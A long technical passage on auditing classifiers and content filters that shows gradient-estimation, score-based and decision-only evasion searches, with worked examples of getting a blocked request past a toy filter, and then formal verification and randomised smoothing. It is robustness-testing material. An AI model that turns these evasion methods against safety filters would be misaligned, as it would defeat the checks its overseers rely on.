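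Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments and confirmed that empirical bias causes failures in tasks with explicit jumps. They also found that the combined estimator needs a lot of tuning, with $\gamma$ ranging from 0.005 to 100,000,000 across tasks. With small samples, the estimator often discarded exact gradients that would have helped.

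They propose a simpler test, which checks whether the gradients vary as much as the outputs imply they should. It trusts the usual weights only if

$$\hat v + \varepsilon_v \ \ge\ 2(1-c)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[f]}{\sigma^2} - 2\,\big\|\overline{\nabla f}\big\|^2,$$

where $\hat v$ is the measured variance of the gradients, $\varepsilon_v$ is an allowance for sampling error, and $\overline{\nabla f}$ is the average gradient. The constant $c$ was 0.3 in their main experiments, and values from 0.1 to 0.9 gave practically the same performance.

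For the toy filter's score, all gradients are identical, so the left side of the test is 0. The right side is about −0.31, so the test passes. For the filter's decision, the left side is again 0, but the outputs vary between 0 and 1 and the right side is about 1.02. The test therefore fails, and the method switches to the output-based estimate.

Onoda and colleagues found that empirical bias hardly mattered on three standard control benchmarks, even with much stiffer contacts than usual. The main obstacle was ordinary gradient noise, and weighting by variance separately at each time step was enough. A content filter with a fixed cutoff is more like the tasks with explicit jumps than like these benchmarks, so auditors have good reason to keep a test for jumps.

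### SPSA and evolution strategies

Both of these methods need only outputs. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, moves all the inputs at once by a random vector $z$ and compares two runs:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x+z)-f(x-z)}{2z_i}.$$

SPSA takes two runs per estimate however many inputs there are, while nudging each input separately would take at least one run per input. Each estimate is noisy, so the auditor usually averages several. Bengio and colleagues point out that SPSA becomes unbiased only as the perturbations shrink towards zero, and they doubt that it suits all-or-nothing changes.

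The toy filter confirms that doubt. Suppose each input moves up or down by 0.4. If both move in the same direction, one of the two runs passes the filter and the other doesn't, so the estimate is (1.25, 1.25). If they move in opposite directions, the filter blocks both runs and the estimate is (0, 0). The average is (0.625, 0.625), which wrongly treats the two inputs as equally important. With moves smaller than 0.3, the estimate is always zero. SPSA still finds a direction that leads past the filter in this example, but an auditor shouldn't use its numbers to rank the inputs.

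Evolution strategies turn the Gaussian estimator $\hat g_0$ into a search. At each step, the program creates noisy copies of the input, runs the system on all of them, and moves the input along the average of the perturbations, weighted by the outputs. A search with 20 steps and 1,000 copies per step uses 20,000 queries. The queries within a step are independent, so they can run in parallel. The total may be acceptable for a small classifier on the auditor's own machine, but expensive or conspicuous on a commercial service.

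### How much noise to use

Every output-based estimate depends on some copies crossing the threshold. The number of runs needed for this rises very quickly as the noise shrinks. The table gives the figures for the toy filter at (1, 0.5):

| Noise per input | Distance to the cutoff, in standard deviations of the score | Average runs per crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 1 | 6 |
| 0.21 | 2 | 44 |
| 0.14 | 3 | 740 |
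| 0.10 | 4 | about 32,000 |
| 0.08 | 5 | about 3.5 million |

At three standard deviations, a batch of 740 runs has a 37% chance of containing no crossing, and the auditor would need about 2,200 runs for a 95% chance of at least one. In a batch without a crossing, the output-based estimate with the constant $b$ is zero and has zero variance, like the average of exact gradients. The test by Onoda and colleagues doesn't detect this either, because the outputs don't vary. An audit that reports a zero gradient should also report how many copies changed the output.

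Systems with many inputs make this harder, because independent perturbations mostly cancel out. For the earlier filter that averages 100 inputs, noise of 0.25 per input leaves the cutoff 12 standard deviations away. Noise that moves all the inputs together would leave it only 1.2 standard deviations away, but the auditor has to guess that this direction is useful.

More noise gives more crossings, but it also describes a wider neighbourhood and may mix several thresholds together. A reasonable procedure is to start with noise wide enough that at least a few percent of copies change the output, then reduce it as the search approaches the threshold. (Noise can also support proofs that no small change will alter an averaged decision, which is a separate use.)

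### Confirming failures on the unmodified system

A stand-in or an average only helps the auditor find inputs that might cause a failure. Before reporting a failure, the auditor must run the exact input through the original system, with its real thresholds, its usual number format and no added noise. If the system itself makes random choices, the auditor should run the input repeatedly and report how often the failure occurs.

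When a search adds noise, the input that makes the system fail is usually a noisy copy, not the point to which the noise was added. At (0.9, 0.1), for example, the toy filter's score is 0.58 and it blocks the request, but about a third of copies with noise of 0.25 get through, so it would be wrong to report (0.9, 0.1) as a failure. The auditor has to save the copy that got through, rerun it, and check that it stays within the permitted changes. If each of the two values may move by at most 0.4 from its starting value, about a fifth of noisy copies of the starting point break that limit.

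## Searching for failures with scores or decisions alone

An evaluator who can only send inputs and read the answers can still search for failures by estimating a gradient from noisy outputs, by trial and error, or by following the boundary between two decisions. A zero gradient can't mislead a search that never computes gradients, but a hard threshold can still leave it without any sign of progress. How often this happens depends on what the system returns with each answer.

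### Random search with scores

Random search changes the input at random and keeps the change if the score improves. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, applied this idea to image classifiers. Their search tries to reduce

$$L = f_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the score for class $k$ and $y$ is the correct class. $L$ is the correct class's lead, and the classifier fails once the lead drops below zero. The search works as follows:

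1. Cover the image with vertical stripes, moving every pixel up or down by the full budget.
2. Pick a square at random and set its pixels to the full budget up or down, choosing one direction per colour.
3. Query the classifier. Keep the change if the lead has shrunk, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the classifier fails or the queries run out.

Each trial moves every input by the full amount allowed, which makes failures easier to find. If each input of the toy filter may move by up to 0.4, moving both by 0.4, randomly up or down, gets the request (1, 0.5) through one time in four, at (0.6, 0.1). Uniform sampling within the same limits succeeded only 3.3% of the time.

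Scores become more valuable as the number of inputs grows. The earlier filter that averages 100 inputs has a margin of 0.3, so with a budget of 0.4 per input, at least 88 inputs must move down to get past it. A random direction almost never moves that many down. A search with scores starts with about 50 inputs down and tries reversing one at a time. Each useful reversal lowers the score by 0.008, so the search can identify it and keep it. This search gets past the filter after about 140 queries on average. With decisions only, useful and harmful reversals both return "blocked", so the search can't identify which ones to keep.

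Andriushchenko and colleagues tested three networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They allowed pixel changes of up to 0.05 and 10,000 queries per image. The search failed on 0.3% of images for the first network and 0.0% for the other two. Successful attacks averaged 197, 73 and 31 queries, respectively. For the third network the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images.

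The design of the random changes strongly affects how many queries the search needs. On the second network, starting from random pixels instead of stripes raised the median from 11 queries to 26. Scattering the changed pixels instead of grouping them in squares raised the average from 73 to 339. Squares and stripes suit networks that process an image in small patches, so an auditor shouldn't expect similar query counts for text or tables.

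Square Attack also found failures that a gradient search missed. In one test on handwritten digits, the gradient search reduced a network's accuracy to 69.2% in one run and to 36.0% with 100 restarts. Square Attack reduced it to 2.4% in a single run. But not every search that avoids gradients is strong. SignHunter, which also uses only scores, left the network with 94.9% accuracy because it tries only extreme combinations of changes, which fit this test's limit badly.

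Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a variant of their search converges, but the proof assumes a smooth objective and no limit on the changes, so it gives no guarantee for a system with hard thresholds. The search also rejects ties, so it stalls when a score is rounded so coarsely that no single square changes it. Simulated annealing, which Coutinho and colleagues used against weightless networks, sometimes accepts steps that don't help, so it can cross stretches where the score stays the same.

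### Following a boundary with decisions only

A search that uses only decisions can start from an input that already gets the other answer and work back towards the original. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced Boundary Attack, which does this by a random walk. It starts with an image of random pixels that the classifier gets wrong. At each step it moves sideways, keeping its distance from the original image, and then slightly closer to it. It keeps the new image only if the classifier still gets it wrong. If far fewer than half of the sideways moves give images that the classifier still gets wrong, the boundary isn't flat at that scale, and the search shortens its steps.

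The search found failures about as close to the original images as those from good gradient attacks, but it was slow. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, it ran the model about 1.2 million times per image. One gradient attack needed about 44 forward and backward passes, and another about 32,000.

HopSkipJump uses its queries better. Boundary Attack discards the steps that fail, although a failed step also shows where the boundary lies. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use both kinds of answer to estimate the boundary's direction. Each round has four steps:

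1. Bisect the line between the original input and a failing one until the two ends nearly meet at the boundary.
2. Move the boundary point a small distance in each of $B$ random directions $u_b$ and record the decisions.
3. Estimate the direction that leads away from the boundary on the failing side:
$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\phi_b - \bar\phi\big)\,u_b,$$
where $\phi_b$ is 1 if the moved copy fails and −1 if it does not, and $\bar\phi$ is the average of these values.
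4. Take a long step in that direction, halving it if necessary until the result still fails. Then start the next round from there.

For the toy filter, a failure is a request that gets through. The auditor starts with the blocked request (1, 0.5) and the allowed request (0, 0). Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.25), scores 0.4 and passes, so the boundary lies between it and (1, 0.5). The next midpoint, (0.75, 0.375), scores 0.6 and is blocked. Further bisections converge on (0.625, 0.3125), which is 0.419 from the blocked request. Each bisection halves the remaining interval, so 20 bisections locate the boundary to within about one millionth of the segment's length.

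The auditor then samples 100 directions around that point. Steps that lower the score pass and the rest fail, so the estimate points roughly along (−0.83, −0.55), typically with an error of about 6 degrees. A step of length 0.419 in the exact direction leads to about (0.28, 0.08), which passes. Bisecting from there towards (1, 0.5) gives a boundary point at (0.639, 0.291), which is 0.417 from the original. The true minimum distance is 0.416, at (0.654, 0.269).

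The second round improved the distance by less than 1% because the first line happened to meet the boundary almost at a right angle. In images, the first crossing is usually a poor one, and most of the queries go into improving it. Chen and colleagues measured the median straight-line distance from the original image after a given number of queries:

| Test | Search | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
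|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, one chosen wrong class | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| ImageNet, one chosen wrong class | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

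Each ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, so a distance of 0.84 corresponds to a typical change of 0.002 per value. An auditor who stopped at 1,000 queries would have reported a distance more than ten times as large. Later methods need even fewer queries. *ADBA* (2024), for example, compares candidate directions using an approximate position for the boundary, and it outperformed four earlier decision-only attacks on six image models.

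### Hard thresholds, noise and starting points

Chen and colleagues also attacked a classifier with no useful gradient anywhere. It turned each pixel of a handwritten digit into 0 or 1 and passed the result to a random forest, a group of decision trees that vote. With the pixel limit at 0.1, HopSkipJump found failures within a distance of 3 for about 96% of images, using 1,000 queries each. With the limit at 0.5, the median distance fell to 3 after 3,000 queries, but getting 99% of images within that distance took 25,000. Boundary Attack still had a median distance of 5 after 25,000 queries. Most pixels in these images are almost black or white, so crossing a limit of 0.5 takes a much larger change than crossing one of 0.1.

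The theory behind the direction estimate assumes that the decision comes from a smooth score, which this classifier doesn't have. Like the noise-based estimates, the estimate gives no direction when all the copies get the same answer, so an auditor should record how the answers split in each round. About half the copies should fail near a locally flat boundary.

Bisection is unreliable when answers are random, because a single wrong answer makes the search discard the half that contains the boundary. Suppose the toy filter adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to its score. The score changes by that much over 2.5% of the line from (1, 0.5) to (0, 0), so after about five bisections the interval is about as narrow as the noise, and further answers are increasingly random. One standard deviation from the cutoff, a single answer is wrong 16% of the time, but the majority of nine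 repeated answers is wrong less than 1% of the time. Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they attacked a classifier that takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of the image. They stopped bisecting earlier, and HopSkipJump still succeeded on 82% of images with 2,000 queries, changing each pixel by at most 0.3.

The starting point can decide which failure a search finds. Suppose a filter blocks a request when $x_1$ is at least 0.4 and $x_2$ is at least 0.3. Bisection from (0, 0.5) towards the blocked request (1, 0.5) stops near (0.4, 0.5), about 0.6 from the blocked request. If the search then samples only points less than 0.2 away from where it stopped, only $x_1$ affects the filter's answers, so the search stays there. A search that starts from (1, 0) finds a failure just over 0.2 from the blocked request. When Brendel and colleagues ran Boundary Attack ten times on one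 image, it settled on two different solutions, though at similar distances. Chen and colleagues warn that a search for a chosen wrong class, which starts from an arbitrary picture of that class, may get stuck at a bad solution.

Bisection also requires two starting inputs that get different decisions. The earlier filter flags a middle range of scores for human review, so an auditor who tests only (0, 0) and (1, 0.5) sees no flag at either point and cannot start bisecting.

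### Searching tabular data

Tables mix numbers with categories, and there is no midpoint between two categories. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) adapts decision-only search to such data. Its method uses SHAP to rank the features by influence and changes the influential ones more often. It makes larger and larger changes until the label flips, then bisects between the last input with the old label and the first with a new one. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values one at a time, keeping each move that preserves the new label. Categories jump to the nearest permitted value in an order based on SHAP.

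Kazoom and colleagues tested eight models on five public datasets. The models included single decision trees, groups of trees, logistic regression, the language model RoBERTa with and without extra training, and TabPFN, a neural network designed for tables. The goal was to make the model output a chosen wrong label, and the search succeeded on 95.4% to 100% of inputs for every combination of model and dataset.

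These rates show that the labels are easy to change, but not how many of the changed labels are failures. The results don't include the size of the edits, and in some datasets a small edit can change the correct answer. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a finished game of noughts and crosses is a win for crosses, and replacing a single symbol can turn a win into a draw. RoBERTa without extra training was right on only 22% of the unedited games, so a changed label there is little evidence about robustness.

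The number of queries required is also unclear. Kazoom and colleagues count iterations, with a maximum of ten, but one iteration can involve several queries, and SHAP also needs many model runs. On the forest-cover and credit-approval data, the search averaged the full ten iterations for almost all models. An evaluator repeating the test should count every query, including those for the ranking, and define which edits leave the correct answer unchanged.

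### How the form of the answer changes the search

*Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) kept the task fixed and varied what the system returned. The three systems judge whether an image is real or came from a particular AI generator, and all of them build on CLIP, a public model that turns images into lists of numbers. The attacker changes each pixel by at most 8/255 and tries to get the image accepted under a chosen false origin.

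The attacker collects up to 4,500 replies from the system, trains a small network to imitate them, uses that network's gradients to edit images, and then tests the edited images on the real system. The small network is a smooth stand-in for the system. Because it learns from replies, the attacker doesn't need access to the system's scoring code.

| What the system returns | Simple linear classifier | Small neural network | Ready-made detector |
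|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for all origins | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One score for "AI-generated" | 91% | 93% | 100% |
| Most likely origin only | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Yes or no | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Yes, no or abstain | 0% | 0% | 9% |

An auditor who can see full scores may not need to search. If the toy filter returned $s$, queries at (1, 0) and (0, 1) would reveal the weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the auditor could calculate the rest. Yao did the same with a classifier that was linear in CLIP's numbers. After 2,048 queries, the reconstructed scores differed from the real ones by less than one ten-millionth.

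Returning less information didn't reliably protect the systems. When the linear classifier returned only yes-or-no answers, 128 replies for training and 128 for validation were enough for the attack to reach 100% success. When it returned a single score, the attack reached 91%. The lower figure probably reflects a weaker attack rather than a safer system, because an attacker who knows the score and the cutoff can work out the yes-or-no answer.

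Abstention made the largest difference, but it changes two things at once. The attacker learns less about borderline images, and those images no longer count as accepted, so an edit must go further to succeed. Raising the limit on replies from 128 to 7,200 per data split (3,000 and 1,500 in practice) increased the success rate against the ready-made detector from 3% to 9%. Yao doesn't treat the zeros as proof of robustness.

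Theory gives some guidance on how much a few short answers can reveal. If the system has a hidden state and any fixed attempt works for at most a share $\rho$ of the possible states, Yao proves that

$$\Pr[\text{success}] \le M^q \rho$$

after $q$ queries with $M$ possible answers each. With yes-or-no answers and $\rho$ equal to one in a billion, 20 queries give at most a 0.1% chance of success, but after 30 queries the bound no longer rules anything out. Allowing a third answer shortens this to 19 queries. Abstention can still help overall if it makes $\rho$ much smaller.

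### Abstaining near the cutoff

Chen and colleagues expected that an "unknown" answer near the boundary would obstruct decision-only searches. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (Gaikwad, 2026) shows that the effect depends on what the adversary already knows. Its example is a fraud filter that accepts transactions below a cutoff on a risk score and may send 30% of them to review, either at random or by picking those closest to the cutoff.

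A gaming adversary knows the cutoff and wants the filter to accept a transaction just below it. Random review hardly helps, because 70% of such transactions still get an immediate answer. Review near the cutoff stops all of them if the review band is wide enough. A learning adversary doesn't know the cutoff and wants to locate it. Review near the cutoff helps this adversary, because an answer of "review" is a clue that the cutoff is close.

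Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of inputs that the learner's reconstruction may get wrong. Let $d$ be the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the family of possible classifiers is. Up to constants and smaller factors, the learner needs

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon}\ \text{queries with random abstention, and}\quad d\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ \text{with abstention near the boundary.}$$

For straight boundaries with two inputs, like the toy filter's, $d$ is 3. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the formulas give 300 and about 20.

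The first rate is a worst case, and it doesn't apply to the fraud filter if the adversary can choose the transactions. Ordinary accept and reject answers show which side of the cutoff a transaction is on, so bisection works under either rule. For straight boundaries and bell-shaped data, the two rates are about the same. The proof of the slower rate assumes that queries reach the informative inputs only about as often as ordinary traffic does, so it is weaker evidence about an adversary who can query those inputs directly.

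The second rate requires a review band no wider than the precision the learner wants. A wider band can hide the exact cutoff, unless its edges are sharp. Suppose the toy filter sends requests with scores from 0.45 up to 0.55 to review. The smallest change that gets (1, 0.5) accepted rises from 0.416 to 0.485, which helps against an adversary trying to game the filter. But an auditor can find both edges of the band by bisection and infer that the original cutoff lies halfway between them. Gaikwad points out that this inference fails if the edges are blurred or the learner doesn't know the band's exact position relative to the cutoff.

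The experiments support the theory less directly than they appear to. In 200 trials on each of two datasets, a gaming adversary with 50 queries always succeeded when the system never abstained or abstained at random on 30% of inputs, and never succeeded when it abstained near the boundary. However, the abstention band covered the whole region that the adversary searched, so this failure followed from the design. Gaikwad also set the band's width to include about 90% of the test inputs, so the experiments compared abstaining on 30% of inputs with abstaining on roughly 90%.

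In the learning experiments, the system returned the nearest input with the opposite label instead of abstaining. That reveals much more than the answer "review" does. Across seven tasks, it reduced the number of queries needed to reach 2% error by a factor of about 5 to 200. This is good evidence that information about the boundary speeds up reconstruction, but it doesn't measure how much an abstention reveals.

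These results also suggest a gap in Yao's test, in which the attacker trained a general imitation of the system and did not bisect to the edges of the abstention region. If abstention stops an attack, an evaluator should try a search that uses each abstention to help locate the boundary.

### Query budgets and failed searches

The published query counts measure different things, so an auditor should check what each one includes:

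| Search | Answers it needs | Queries in the published tests |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | scores | 31 to 197 on average for ImageNet networks; up to 1 million per image for hardened digit classifiers |
| Boundary Attack | decisions | about 1.2 million per image to converge on ResNet-50 |
| HopSkipJump | decisions | usually 1,000 to 25,000 per image |
| Tabular search | decisions and a SHAP ranking | not reported |
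| Trained imitation | any of the types tested | up to 4,500 in the comparison of answer types and 9,000 against a system not built on CLIP, shared by all images |

On a commercial service, these differences determine whether an audit is practical. Chen and colleagues cite a limit of 1,800 requests per minute for Google's image service in 2019. At that rate, 25,000 queries take 14 minutes and 1.2 million take 11 hours. Testing 1,000 images with 25,000 queries each takes almost ten days. The operator may also notice thousands of nearly identical requests and block them, so an auditor should arrange the test with the operator beforehand.

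A search can still be missing failures when its success rate has stopped rising. As a check, Yao also ran a random search guided by the score. Against the linear classifier, it succeeded 34% of the time with 128 queries and 41% with either 512 or 7,200. The trained imitation reached 91% when the system returned a single score. An auditor who relied on the random search would have counted many vulnerable images as safe.

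In the same study, an attack using an imitation built on CLIP targeted a system that did not use CLIP. The attack made AI-generated images pass as real in 45 of 117 cases, but never made a real image pass as AI-generated in 122 attempts. The result of 0 out of 122 suggests that this attack succeeds on less than about 2.5% of similar real images, though a better attack might succeed more often.

Before relying on a failed search, the auditor should run it on a similar system with known failures, using the same type of answer and the same number of queries. If it misses those failures too, its original result is weak evidence about the audited system. The report should give the number of starting points, how often the system gave different answers to the same input, and the distance to the closest failure found after each stage of the query budget. That distance is only an upper limit on the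 distance to the nearest failure. For the toy filter, finding a failure at 0.417 shows that the nearest is no farther than that, but the search can't rule out one at 0.2.

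## Proving that no failure exists within a limit

Even if a search finds no failure, a better search might. A proof covers every input within the limit. For the toy filter, the proof is a short calculation. The score falls fastest in the direction (−0.6, −0.4), by 0.721 per unit of distance, and it has to fall by 0.3 for a request to get through, so no request less than 0.416 (0.3/0.721) away from (1, 0.5) can do so.

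Most systems are too complicated for such a calculation and need software. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which either find a failure or prove that none exists, from conservative methods, which may give no answer even when the system is safe. The paper studies randomised smoothing, a provable defence that Lecuyer and colleagues had recently proposed. Randomised smoothing adds noise and a majority vote to a system to make a proof easy.

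### Thresholds as yes-or-no variables

An exact method describes the system as a list of constraints and gives them to a general-purpose solver. A hard threshold becomes a variable that can only be 0 or 1. For the toy filter, with inputs between 0 and 1, the nearest failure $(x'_1, x'_2)$ is the solution of

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad & (x'_1 - 1)^2 + (x'_2 - 0.5)^2\\ \text{subject to}\quad & s = 0.6\,x'_1 + 0.4\,x'_2,\\ & 0.5\,D \le s \le 0.5 + 0.5\,D,\\ & D \in \{0,1\},\quad D = 0,\quad 0 \le x'_1, x'_2 \le 1.\end{aligned}$$

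The constraints keep the score between 0.5 and 1 if $D$ is 1, and between 0 and 0.5 if $D$ is 0. Setting $D = 0$ limits the search to requests that get through. The minimum squared distance is 0.173, at (0.654, 0.269), so the distance is 0.416. Because solvers can't handle "strictly less than", this point lies exactly on the cutoff, where the real filter still blocks. Requiring a score of at most 0.4999 gives a request that the real filter lets through, and the distance is still 0.416 to three decimals.

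The squared terms make this a quadratic program. If the auditor instead minimises the largest change to any input, every formula is linear and the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program. Its minimum is 0.3. The auditor can also set a limit on the changes, for example 0.2 per input, and ask the solver for any solution within it. The solver reports that none exists, which proves that the filter blocks every request within that limit.

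$D$ becomes useful only when several thresholds interact, as in the filter from the previous section that blocks when $x_1 \ge 0.4$ and $x_2 \ge 0.3$. A local search on that filter got stuck about 0.6 from the blocked request (1, 0.5), although a failure lay just over 0.2 away. An exact method gives each condition its own variable and requires $D_1 + D_2 \le 1$. Suppose the solver tries $D_1 = 1$ and $D_2 = 0$ first and finds the failure just over 0.2 away. Every solution with $D_1 = 0$ has $x_1$ below 0.4, so it is at least 0.6 away, and the solver can discard all of them without checking $D_2$. This procedure, called branch and bound, can't settle on a failure that isn't the nearest.

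Other solvers work with logic directly. To prove that this filter blocks every request within 0.15 per input of (1, 0.5), the solver assumes that one gets through. Then either $x_1 < 0.4$, which contradicts $x_1 \ge 0.85$, or $x_2 < 0.3$, which contradicts $x_2 \ge 0.35$. Both cases are impossible, which completes the proof. On larger problems, these solvers record each contradictory combination so that they never explore it again.

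### Decision-tree ensembles

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) gives such a program for classifiers that add up the outputs of a group of decision trees and compare the sum with a cutoff. Its small example has one tree, which first tests whether $x_1 < 2$. If so, the tree returns −2 when $x_1 < 1$ and 1 otherwise. If not, it returns −1 when $x_2 < 1$ and 2 otherwise. The input (0, 3) gets −2, and the auditor wants the nearest input that gets at least 0.

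Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ equal 1 when $x_1 < 1$, $x_1 < 2$ and $x_2 < 1$, respectively, and let $\ell_1$ to $\ell_4$ mark the leaf that the input reaches. The program is

$$\begin{aligned}\text{minimise}\quad & 4 - a - 3b + 4c\\ \text{subject to}\quad & a \le b,\\ & \ell_1 + \ell_2 = b,\quad \ell_3 + \ell_4 = 1 - b,\\ & \ell_1 \le a \le 1 - \ell_2,\quad \ell_3 \le c \le 1 - \ell_4,\\ & -2\ell_1 + \ell_2 - \ell_3 + 2\ell_4 \ge 0,\\ & a, b, c \in \{0,1\},\quad 0 \le \ell_i \le 1.\end{aligned}$$

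The objective is the squared distance from (0, 3). The constraint $a \le b$ holds because any number below 1 is also below 2. The next two lines ensure that exactly one leaf variable equals 1 and that it agrees with the answers along its path. The inequality after them requires the new decision. The solution is $a = 0$, $b = 1$, $c = 0$, which means raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1, at a distance of 1.

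For an ensemble, the auditor writes these constraints for every tree and adds up all the leaf values. The program grows in proportion to the model, but the solving time can grow much faster. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input gets a positive total is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into an ensemble with one tree per rule. Each tree returns 1 if the input satisfies its rule, and minus the number of rules if it doesn't. The total is therefore positive only if the input satisfies every rule.

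Trained models can be easier to check than this worst case. Kantchelian and colleagues computed the nearest failure for 100 images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6, on both a random forest of 80 trees and a model of 1,000 boosted trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. Both models misclassified at most 0.25% of test images, yet they were the easiest to fool of the seven models under all four distance measures. The solver could not be used on two of the others, a neural network and a support vector machine, so their reported distances came from searches. These two models may be less robust than they look, because a search can miss nearer failures.

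Kantchelian and colleagues then hardened the boosted model by training it on altered images. After a day on a six-core machine, the solver had still not finished computing a single exact answer. The best failures it had found after an hour suggested that an attacker would have to change many more pixels than before. But the hardened model was easier to fool than the original when they measured the size of the changes instead of the number of pixels changed, so claims of robustness should include the distance measure.

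*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports running times of 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset. Running time grew exponentially with model size. Boosted trees seemed faster to verify than random forests, although differences in depth and number of trees may explain part of the gap.

### ReLU networks and binarised networks

ReLU has a kink instead of a jump, but an exact method still needs a yes-or-no variable for it. If the input $z$ of a ReLU can range from $L < 0$ to $U > 0$, the constraints for its output $y$ are

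$$y \ge 0,\quad y \ge z,\quad y \le U a,\quad y \le z - L(1-a),\quad a \in \{0,1\}.$$

The constraints give $y = z$ when $a = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $a = 0$. If $z$ can't change sign within the limit, $a$ is unnecessary. Verification tools therefore try to show early that as many neurons as possible stay on one side of zero.

Bound propagation can prove that no failure exists within a limit by carrying a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. If each input of the toy filter may move by 0.2, then $x_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.7. The score then lies between 0.6 and 1.0, which completes the proof. But simple ranges can be far too wide. For $x - x$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, they give −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Splitting the range of $x$ in half also halves the error. The leading tools use tighter bounds and split the problem only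 where the bounds are too loose to decide it.

Jumps make loose bounds much worse. If $z$ lies between −0.01 and 0.01, a ReLU's output can vary by only 0.01, but the output of a binarised neuron, which is −1 or 1 depending on the sign of $z$, can vary by 2.

For weightless networks, counting the thresholds within reach of an input gives a conservative proof with almost no computation, but adding a few thresholds can make this method fail. Coutinho and colleagues calculated that moving each pixel in handwritten digits by up to 0.15 can change a bit for 10.3% of pixels when there are four evenly spaced thresholds. With six, it can change a bit for every pixel, because the thresholds are only 0.143 apart.

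### Results from the 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round. Its main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, proving that the property held in 1,982 and finding a failure in 1,182. The table shows some of its results.

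| Networks | Problems | Proved | Failure found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 300 neurons | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers, about 4,000 parameters | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers, 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifiers trained to be provable | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
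| Small vision transformers, about 70,000 parameters | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers, 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Some of the collision-avoidance problems originally took days or never finished, and α,β-CROWN now solves many of them in about two seconds. The VGG-16 result is a large advance on 2019, when Cohen and colleagues reported that exact methods had not worked beyond about 100,000 activations. But a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG-16 problems change only one pixel, while the problems for the much smaller transformers change a whole image. One set of problems uses networks that were rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes them harder to verify.

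α,β-CROWN found failures in 80% of the problems on binarised networks, so an exact answer can be very useful even without a proof. These problems cover only nine images at five sizes of change, so they are weak evidence about binarised networks in general.

A reported proof is harder to check than a reported failure, which anyone can confirm by running the input. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong or unsupported answer. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The developers of that test had removed images with known failures, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Ladner and colleagues would like to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an auditor should use two independent tools and include some problems with planted failures.

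Rounding leaves another gap between the proof and the deployed system, because many verification methods reason about exact arithmetic but deployed networks round their results. The competition accepts a failing input without penalty if the network's output misses the required condition by up to 0.0001. An auditor can reduce this problem by proving a slightly stronger property, such as that the toy filter's score stays above 0.501 instead of 0.5.

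### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier $f$ with one that runs $f$ on many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ on each input value. The proof needs only the probability $p$ that $f$ gives the most common answer on a noisy copy.

Suppose someone moves the input by $\delta$. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, so copies far out in the direction of $\delta$ become more likely. In the worst case, $f$ gives the other answer exactly there, beyond a straight boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Since $f$ gives the majority answer with probability $p$ before the move, this boundary lies $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original input, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\Phi^{-1}$ its inverse. After the move, the probability of the majority answer is

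$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as the move is shorter than the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With more than two classes, $R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers.

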